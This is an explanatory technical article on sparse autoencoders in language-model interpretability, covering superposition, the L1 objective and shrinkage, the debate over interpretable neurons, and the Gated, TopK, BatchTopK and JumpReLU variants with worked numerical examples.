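# Dictionary learning for interpretability: how reconstruction and sparsity decide which directions a sparse autoencoder keeps

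## Hidden states, feature directions and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to take apart the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, called a dictionary, which it learns during training. This approach is known as dictionary learning or sparse coding, and it is about two decades older than large language models. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, adopted it because many of the learned patterns match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. However, training determines which patterns the dictionary holds by measuring how accurately the activity is rebuilt and how few patterns each snapshot uses, not whether a person can name them.

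### "Canada" as a sum of directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state or activation vector. A list of four thousand numbers is also a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1 from the origin.

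Take an invented model whose hidden states have only four numbers, and suppose that three properties correspond to these directions:

- country: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- North America: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- starts with C: (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

The hidden state for "Canada" might then be 3 × country + 2 × North America + 1 × starts with C, or (3, 2, 0.6, 0.8). Each multiplier gives the strength of a property. "Mexico" would share the first two terms, and "carrot" only the last. The directions can't be identified from these four numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions and their multipliers from hidden states.

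A feature is a property that the network represents as a direction in this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states the general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. The Canada sum relies on two narrower claims, which Hewitt (2026) quotes from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They are that a feature's presence amounts to adding its direction, and that a stronger presence amounts to a longer arrow.

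Hewitt thinks it is unsafe to assume that a vector keeps its meaning when scaled, or that the meanings of two vectors combine when the vectors are added. In his experiments, he steers models by adding a vector to their hidden states as they run, which changes their output. He found a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third. One objection is that he obtained these vectors by optimization, so they may be nothing like what a model produces on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good account of which vectors count as natural. He grants that additive steering and linear readouts work well in practice, and that some directions may be truly linear. The linear representation hypothesis seems best treated as an approximation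 that often holds.

### More features than dimensions

Four dimensions can contain only four mutually perpendicular directions, so a fifth has to overlap with some of the others. Let the direction for "vegetable" be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The simplest way to measure how much of it a hidden state contains is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For "Canada" this gives 1.5 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.2. A strong reading like this for a property that Canada lacks is called interference.

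Interference is much milder in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, and the space has room for vastly more than 4,096 directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. As Templeton and colleagues word it, the superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

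Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block that processes each token's hidden state separately. If a model has more features than neurons, some features must share neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because rotation alone can produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Rotating the country and North America directions by 45 degrees within their plane makes each of the first two entries respond to both properties, although the directions are still perpendicular and so do not overlap.

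Overlapping features can be separated if most of them are absent most of the time. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Let the hidden state be the single number h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear estimate of f₁ is half of h plus a constant, which leaves half of the feature's variance unexplained however small p is. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, does better when p is small. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer except when both features are present and cancel. This recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. The linear readout is better when p is greater than 1/3.

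Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the width grows nearly quadratically with the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

These results assume that the feature directions are known. In a language model they are not, but sparsity also helps to find them. In a plane with three feature directions, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) equals 2c, but it also equals 1.2a + 1.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b + c, and infinitely many other combinations. If features are rare, the combination with only one feature is the most likely. Over many tokens, rare features also make the directions visible, because the states with just one feature present lie along three rays. If all three features were present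 on every token in varying amounts, the points would fill the wedge between a and b, and c would not stand out.

### From photographs to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to images in 1996. They took small patches of nature photographs and looked for a set of patterns such that each patch could be rebuilt from only a few of them. Edges were not built into the method, but the patterns it found were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

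Work on language began with word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems used to represent words. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and that sparse coding with about 2,000 directions can separate them. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the hidden states of transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

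Classical sparse coding solves an optimization problem for every example, which takes a lot of computation over billions of tokens. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report that instead used an autoencoder, which, once trained, decomposes each example in a single pass. They tested it on artificial data with known features, so they could check that the autoencoder found them. Two 2023 papers applied the method to real language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presented it as an answer to polysemantic neurons, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 units.

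The autoencoder in these papers has two parts. An encoder takes the hidden state x and computes one number for each of its units: a dot product with that unit's encoder direction, plus a constant, passed through a ReLU. A decoder multiplies each number by that unit's decoder direction and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant vector, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and dᵢ is that unit's decoder direction. Training pushes x̂ towards x and most of the aᵢ to zero. The list of activations for one hidden state is called its code.

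A feature is a property that the network is supposed to represent, whether or not any autoencoder finds it, and a latent is a unit of the autoencoder. Anthropic's papers also call latents features. However, a latent may match a feature, mix two features or capture only part of one, and some features may have no matching latent.

Two numbers describe how well a trained autoencoder does what its training demands. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually given as an average. If "Canada" activates just three latents, its L0 is 3. Explained variance compares the error of the reconstruction with the spread of the hidden states themselves:

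explained variance = 1 − (mean squared distance from x to x̂) / (mean squared distance from x to the average hidden state)

If the mean squared distance of hidden states from their average is 200 and the mean squared reconstruction error is 70, explained variance is 0.65. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained.

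In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three had an explained variance of at least 0.65 and an average L0 (the number of latents active on a token) below 300, which is fewer than one latent in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. OpenAI followed within weeks with a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which used a rule called TopK to limit the number of active latents.

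Explained variance is a poor measure of whether the missing part matters. A stricter test replaces the hidden state with its reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum notes, Bushnaq writes that the best reported result he knew of, from the GPT-4 dictionary, was a tenth of the original model's performance. He adds that a perfect score would prove little by itself, since anyone can reconstruct a hidden state perfectly by listing its entries. Accurate reconstruction is useful only if the code is also short and readable.

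### The case for reading neurons directly

Learned dictionaries became popular on the premise that neurons are too tangled to study one at a time, and early measurements supported this. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 on the company's interpretability scale, which ran to 14. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata reports both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that the field misread its evidence. He started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

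Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons was the field's standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now holds that it detects a V shape common to both. Almost no neuron in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements, and by his count 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

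From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in language models have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) He attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending what they detect during training. For example, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function.

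*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports more careful measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Automated research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron, but only where the neuron fires strongly.

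In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their outputs rather than by the inputs that activate them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the token "John" both after a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output does the same thing in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This conflicts with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which three months earlier had assumed that each neuron activation contributes to several features.

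Some of the replies are general. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, and whether the results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

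The most concrete reply comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number seems to matter more for anyone who hopes to explain a single prediction by reading the neurons behind it. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one always-active expert out of the pruning. When that expert's neurons are ranked with the rest, the share needed is 12% rather than 7.8%.

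A Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary needs fewer than 300 latents per token, but that count covers only one layer, and the reconstruction misses up to a third of the variance. Comparing this latent count with a neuron count therefore does not show that learned dictionaries are sparser. In a direct comparison, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

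If Goodfire is right, MLP neurons can be interpreted directly, and a dictionary trained on them replaces them with an approximation. The network would already have a dictionary. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and these fixed vectors can partly serve as decoder directions without further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steered models about as well as trained methods did. The chosen neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

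The case for neurons applies less well to dictionaries trained on the residual stream, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts much of that case but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. The dimensions of the largest Gemma 3 model support her view, since about 1.3 million neurons all write into a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. Even if each neuron is readable, its output vector has to overlap with many others there, so a hidden state taken from the stream is still a sum that has to be separated into its parts.

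## The training objective, term by term

Training adjusts a sparse autoencoder to lower its loss. In the design Anthropic published in 2023, the loss adds two terms, one for how far the reconstruction is from the hidden state and one for the total activation in the code.

### One hidden state through the autoencoder

Suppose every hidden state in the four-number model also contains a constant offset of (1, 1, 1, 1). The hidden state for "Canada" is then x = (4, 3, 1.6, 1.8). A trained autoencoder has a latent for each of the three earlier directions (country, North America, starts with C) and a fourth for "plural", with direction (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic simple, each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and each encoder constant is −0.2.

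1. Subtract the bias b = (1, 1, 1, 1). This leaves (3, 2, 0.6, 0.8).
2. Encode. The dot products with the four encoder directions are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding the constant gives 2.8, 1.8, 0.8 and −0.2.
3. Apply the ReLU, which turns −0.2 into 0. The code is (2.8, 1.8, 0.8, 0), with an L0 of 3.
4. Decode. Multiplying each decoder direction by its activation, adding the results and putting the bias back gives x̂ = (3.8, 2.8, 1.48, 1.64).
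5. Compare. The residual x − x̂ is (0.2, 0.2, 0.12, 0.16), and its squared length is 0.12.

Some versions skip the first step, subtracting b. They can still compute the same functions, because subtracting b only shifts each dot product by a fixed amount, and adjusting the encoder constant can produce the same shift.

In real autoencoders the encoder and decoder directions of a latent differ. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's 2023 results, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). They differ because the decoder direction has to match the feature, while the encoder direction has to distinguish it from its neighbours. For example, the earlier "vegetable" direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives a reading of 3.2 for Canada when used as an encoder direction. The encoder direction (−2, 0, 2, 2) gives −3.2 for Canada, which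 the ReLU turns into 0, and still gives the correct reading of 2 for a state that contains only vegetable at strength 2.

### What each term does

For one hidden state, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, scaled by λ, a positive number that researchers choose before training. Training lowers the average of this loss over many hidden states.

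With λ = 0.4, the code for Canada has an error of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.4 × 5.4 = 2.16, for a total loss of 2.28. The fully accurate code (3, 2, 1, 0) has no error, but its penalty is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so its loss is higher.

Without the sparsity penalty, a dictionary can reach zero error by copying each entry of the hidden state, with one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. Any rotation of these latents does equally well, so the error term alone doesn't favor one set of directions over another. The penalty alone is lowest when every latent is always off, in which case the best reconstruction is the average hidden state and explained variance is 0.

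The penalty depends on the total amount of activation, so one latent at 4 adds the same penalty as four latents at 1. It still tends to select codes with few active latents. The earlier hidden state (1.2, 1.6), in a plane with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can be reconstructed exactly by the codes (0, 0, 2), (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 1). Their penalties are 2λ, 2.8λ and 2.4λ. Each active latent contributes an arrow as long as its activation, and the penalty is proportional to the total length of these arrows laid end to end. A single straight arrow to the hidden state is the shortest route, so the first code has the lowest penalty. But the penalty only approximates a count of active latents, since the code with three has a lower penalty than the code with two.

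After each batch of hidden states, gradient descent changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The residual r is x − x̂. For an active latent i, a small increase in activation changes the loss at the rate λ − 2(r · dᵢ), where r · dᵢ is the component of the residual along the latent's decoder direction. If this component is larger than λ/2, the step changes the encoder so that the latent fires more strongly on similar hidden states, and if it is smaller, more weakly. For Canada, the component is 0.2 for each of the three active latents, which is exactly λ/2, so the step pushes their activations neither up nor down. The step also turns each active latent's decoder direction towards the residual, in proportion to the activation. Latents that are off receive no update from that hidden state.

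### Why decoder directions have length 1

The loss described so far can be lowered without making the activations any sparser. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every encoder direction and encoder constant leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it lowers the activations for Canada to 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 and the penalty from 2.16 to 1.08. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small, while just as many latents fire. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give this as the reason for fixing the length of decoder directions at 1.

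The simplest way to enforce the limit is to rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each update. Anthropic found it slightly better to remove, before the update, the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a direction. Google did both when training its autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

Another solution lets the lengths vary and charges for them:

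penalty = λ × (a₁‖d₁‖ + a₂‖d₂‖ + … + aₙ‖dₙ‖)

Doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves each product unchanged, so it does not lower the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the versions with fixed and variable lengths have the same best solutions, apart from scaling. Training may still reach those solutions more easily in one version. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the variable-length version and described it as probably the most important improvement to the company's training method since 2023, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used it. After training, each decoder direction can be rescaled to length 1 without changing any reconstruction, by dividing it by its length and multiplying the latent's encoder direction and constant by the same number.

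### The training loop

Training starts by running the language model on a large body of text and recording its hidden states at one layer. For their 2023 autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many texts. Each training step then computes the codes and reconstructions for one batch, averages the loss, and updates the autoencoder's parameters. The usual update rule is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

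Researchers usually multiply all hidden states by one constant first, because the typical length of hidden states can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Making hidden states ten times longer multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty only by 10, so λ would have to be ten times larger to give the same result. Templeton and colleagues scaled hidden states so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and set λ to 5. McDougall and colleagues scaled the average squared length to 1. Values of λ from different papers are comparable only after converting for the scaling and for whether the error is summed or averaged over the vector's entries.

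A few hidden states are extremely long, and they dominate the error because it is squared. One that is 100 times longer than usual can contribute 10,000 times as much. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, removes these states, which mostly come from the first token of a text. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope releases leave out start, end and padding tokens.

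Most current projects enforce sparsity without an L1 penalty, but the rest of the training is much the same. The dictionaries in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) have 65,536 latents for hidden states of 4,096 numbers and were trained on one billion tokens in batches of 32,000. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports the same number of latents, with half as many tokens and batches of 2,048. Both runs used far less data than Anthropic's 2023 run, which used 8 billion hidden states. Public releases cover more layers and widths. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate autoencoder for every layer of seven models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each, and the widest autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million.

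The penalty often starts at zero. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, λ rises to its full value over the first 5% of training. This presumably gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty can switch them off.

### One latent and one direction

The effect of the penalty is easiest to calculate for a single latent. Suppose that the hidden state, after subtracting the bias, lies exactly along the latent's decoder direction with strength a. Let z be the activation, which cannot be negative. The loss is

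(a − z)² + λz

Its slope is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, this value is negative, so the best allowed activation is 0. The rule is therefore

z = a − λ/2 if a > λ/2, and z = 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. An encoder can compute it exactly if the encoder direction equals the decoder direction and the constant is −λ/2, which is why the constants in the Canada example were −0.2.

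With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8. The error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the loss is 0.36. With the latent off, the loss would be 1.0, so using the latent lowers the loss by 0.64, which is 0.8². In general, the loss is a² with the latent off and λa − λ²/4 with the latent at its best activation, a reduction of (a − λ/2)².

The Claude 3 Sonnet setup used a λ of 5, so the threshold was 2.5. If hidden states had 4,096 dimensions, their typical length under that scaling would be 64. A lone direction would then have to make up about 4% of a hidden state's length before its latent could lower the loss.

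In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that soft thresholding applies separately to each latent when all decoder directions are perpendicular. The penalty therefore removes information that is spread thinly. With λ = 0.4, a property of strength 1 along one direction keeps an activation of 0.8. The same strength spread evenly over 25 perpendicular directions is only 0.2 along each, so all 25 latents stay off. Ma and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may therefore capture a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in a reasoning text, and lose the more varied activity that accompanies it. However, their proof assumes a fixed dictionary, and training might find a single direction for a combination that recurs often.

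If directions overlap, the rule is only approximate. If we added a vegetable latent to the Canada example, the residual, (0.2, 0.2, 0.12, 0.16), would have a dot product of 0.34 with the vegetable direction, which is above the threshold of 0.2. Activating vegetable at 0.14 would lower the loss from 2.28 to about 2.26, even though Canada is not a vegetable. An encoder might not be able to produce that activation.

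### Shrinkage

The missing λ/2 is a systematic bias called shrinkage. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak activations lose the largest share of their strength. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 3 becomes 2.8, a loss of 7%, while a strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, a loss of 67%.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a forum post from a research training programme, looks for this bias in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84–89% as long as the hidden states. Shrinkage could explain this, but so could features missing from the dictionary. To separate these causes, the post's experiments froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired, and continued to train the decoder and one scaling factor per latent without the penalty. The lengths rose to 92–98% in those layers, but the squared error fell by only about 9%.

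Shrinkage accounted for much more of the error in a test on artificial data. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an L1 autoencoder on a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. Refitting the activations without changing which latents were active raised the activations by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. The two corrections are not equivalent, because a single scaling factor cannot restore the fixed amount that shrinkage removes. For example, 0.8 needs a factor of 1.25 to return to 1, while 2.8 needs a factor of 1.07 to return to 3. Even so, the contrast suggests most of the error in Pythia had other causes, such as missing features.

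The single-latent calculation also implies that shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature occurs. But in the Pythia results, latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, even after allowing for how strongly they fired. The post does not explain why. Weakly firing latents did need larger scaling factors, as the calculation predicts.

Later designs avoid or reduce shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength.

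### Why the L1 penalty gives exact zeros

If the penalty were λz² instead of λz, the best activation would be a/(1 + λ), which is smaller than a but zero only when a is zero. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 0.1 would give an activation of about 0.07, whereas the L1 penalty gives exactly 0.

L1 and squared penalties have different effects because their slopes at zero differ. As a latent's activation z rises from zero, the squared error initially falls at a rate of 2a. The L1 penalty rises at the rate λ from the start, so the latent stays off unless 2a is greater than λ. A squared penalty rises at the rate 2λz, which is zero when z is zero, so the latent turns on whenever the input contains any of its direction, however little.

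Squaring also lowers the penalty for spreading activation over several latents. For the hidden state (1.2, 1.6), the codes with one, two and three active latents would have squared penalties of 4λ, 4λ and 2λ, so the three-latent code would have the lowest.

### Error against L0

λ sets the price of activation. At the best solution, one more unit of total activation would reduce the squared error by λ, which is exactly what it would add to the penalty. A higher λ therefore gives less activation and more error, and usually fewer active latents. Researchers show this trade-off by training several autoencoders with different values of λ and plotting error against L0. Anthropic published these results for the residual stream of a four-layer model, using 131,072 latents each time:

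| λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts when it runs on the reconstructions, where 1 means as well as it did without them. Each latent removed adds more to the error towards the sparse end, from about 0.0014 between the first two rows to about 0.0037 between the last two.

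Researchers usually read the curve as a frontier of the best available trade-offs, and count one method as better than another if it has less error at every L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare their design with the classic one in this way, using loss recovered instead of error. The choice of measure can matter. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the target L0 from 80 to 160 on a Qwen model. Explained variance barely changed, but the model's predictions generally improved.

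The curve does not show which point is best. For most users, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an L0 of about 30–60 and a width of about 262,000. Templeton and colleagues chose λ = 5 because dictionaries with a low loss at that value tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice.

L0 is also less stable than the quantities in the loss. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the total activation by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Many weak activations can disappear with almost no effect on the loss, because it includes the sum of the activations rather than their number. A lower error at the same L0 doesn't guarantee better directions either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when too few latents are allowed to fire, latents that mix features can reconstruct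 more accurately than latents that don't.

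## Ways of enforcing sparsity

To avoid shrinkage, most designs since 2024 keep the decoder and the squared error but replace the L1 penalty with a threshold that leaves the activations above it unchanged. They differ mainly in how they set and train that threshold.

Suppose that four latents have perpendicular decoder directions, and that a hidden state, after subtracting the bias, contains them at strengths 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3. Ideally trained autoencoders would give these codes:

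| Method | Setting | Code | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.4 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| L1 | λ = 0.6 | 1.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Gated | λ = 0.6 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0 | 3 | 0.09 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| JumpReLU | threshold 0.8 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0 | 3 | 0.09 |

The L1 penalty sets the weakest latent to zero only if λ is at least 0.6, and at 0.6 it also lowers each of the others by 0.3. The Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders keep the same three latents with a quarter of the error.

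### Gated autoencoders

The Gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes two numbers for each latent. The gate gᵢ determines whether the latent fires, and the magnitude mᵢ determines how strongly:

aᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and aᵢ = 0 otherwise

Both numbers come from the same encoder direction, but each has its own constant, and the magnitude has its own scale. The extra constant and the scale add only two parameters per latent.

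The gate is hard to train because it acts as a switch. A small change in gᵢ almost never changes whether the latent fires, so the reconstruction error gives the gate no gradient. The loss therefore has two extra terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the positive gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

Here x̂′ is a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as activations. Without it, the penalty would close every gate. The last two terms are the old L1 objective, so the gate values shrink as before. In the example they would be 1.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. But the main reconstruction uses only their signs. The magnitudes carry no penalty, so they do not shrink. Training also blocks gradients from x̂′ to the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't distort the dictionary.

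The second reconstruction adds 50% to the computation in a training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders in their comparison 50% more latents. Even so, across a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated autoencoders typically reached similar loss recovered with only about half as many active latents. Their reconstructions were also no longer systematically too short. Raters who did not know which design a latent came from found latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

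Shi and colleagues note that better directions explained most of this gain, while removing the shrinkage of activations alone explained a small part. One possible reason is that updates to the decoder directions depend on the residual, which under an L1 penalty always contains the λ/2 missing from every other active latent. Rescaling the activations after training would not undo the effect on the directions.

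### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. The encoder computes a dot product for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

a = TopK(W(x − b))

W is the matrix of encoder directions. The loss is the squared error, usually with an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. For a latent that TopK keeps, a small increase in activation changes the error at the rate −2(r · dᵢ), where r is the residual and dᵢ is the latent's direction. This is the earlier gradient without the λ term, so it is zero only when the residual has no component along dᵢ. Latents outside the top k get no gradient from the main error.

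Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether TopK removes shrinkage. They refitted the activations while keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed. The activations tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders, while in TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and were equally increases and decreases. Refitting closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, which again suggests that the L1 penalty also leads to worse directions or a worse choice of latents.

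With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had less error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the width of the dictionary. With 131,072 latents, it also did the least damage to GPT-2's predictions, and runs on GPT-4 gave a similar but less certain result. Gao and colleagues report a loss recovered of 98.2% for the GPT-4 dictionary, even though its reconstructions left the model only about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Loss recovered looks high partly because its zero point is a model with the hidden state deleted, which predicts very badly. A difference of one or two points between designs can therefore matter a lot.

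TopK has its own bias because it gives every token exactly k latents, regardless of how much the token's hidden state contains. Suppose a second token has strengths 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With k = 2, TopK uses a latent for the 0.2 but drops the 0.9 from the first token. The total squared error is 0.91.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to the whole batch. For n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest activations, wherever they occur. In the example these are 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The average is still two per token, but the error falls to 0.14. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of the multiplier that enforces the limit by penalizing activation. BatchTopK in effect uses one multiplier for the whole batch, while TopK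 uses a separate one for each token.

Gradients pass through the kept latents, as in TopK. After training, however, a token's code should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore take the smallest positive activation in each of many batches and use the average as one fixed threshold for all latents.

BatchTopK reconstructed the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did for k of 16, 32 and 64. It used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the codes with the fewest latents were for the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

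### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ and learns it during training. If zᵢ is the encoder's reading for latent i (the dot product plus the constant), then

aᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and aᵢ = 0 otherwise

An ordinary ReLU can remove weak false activations only with a more negative bias, which also lowers the true ones. A separate threshold can remove the weak activations without lowering the rest. A Gated autoencoder whose gate and magnitude share a direction computes the same kind of function as a ReLU with a separate threshold, but learns the threshold differently. Its threshold depends on its biases and scale.

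Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + μ × (number of active latents)

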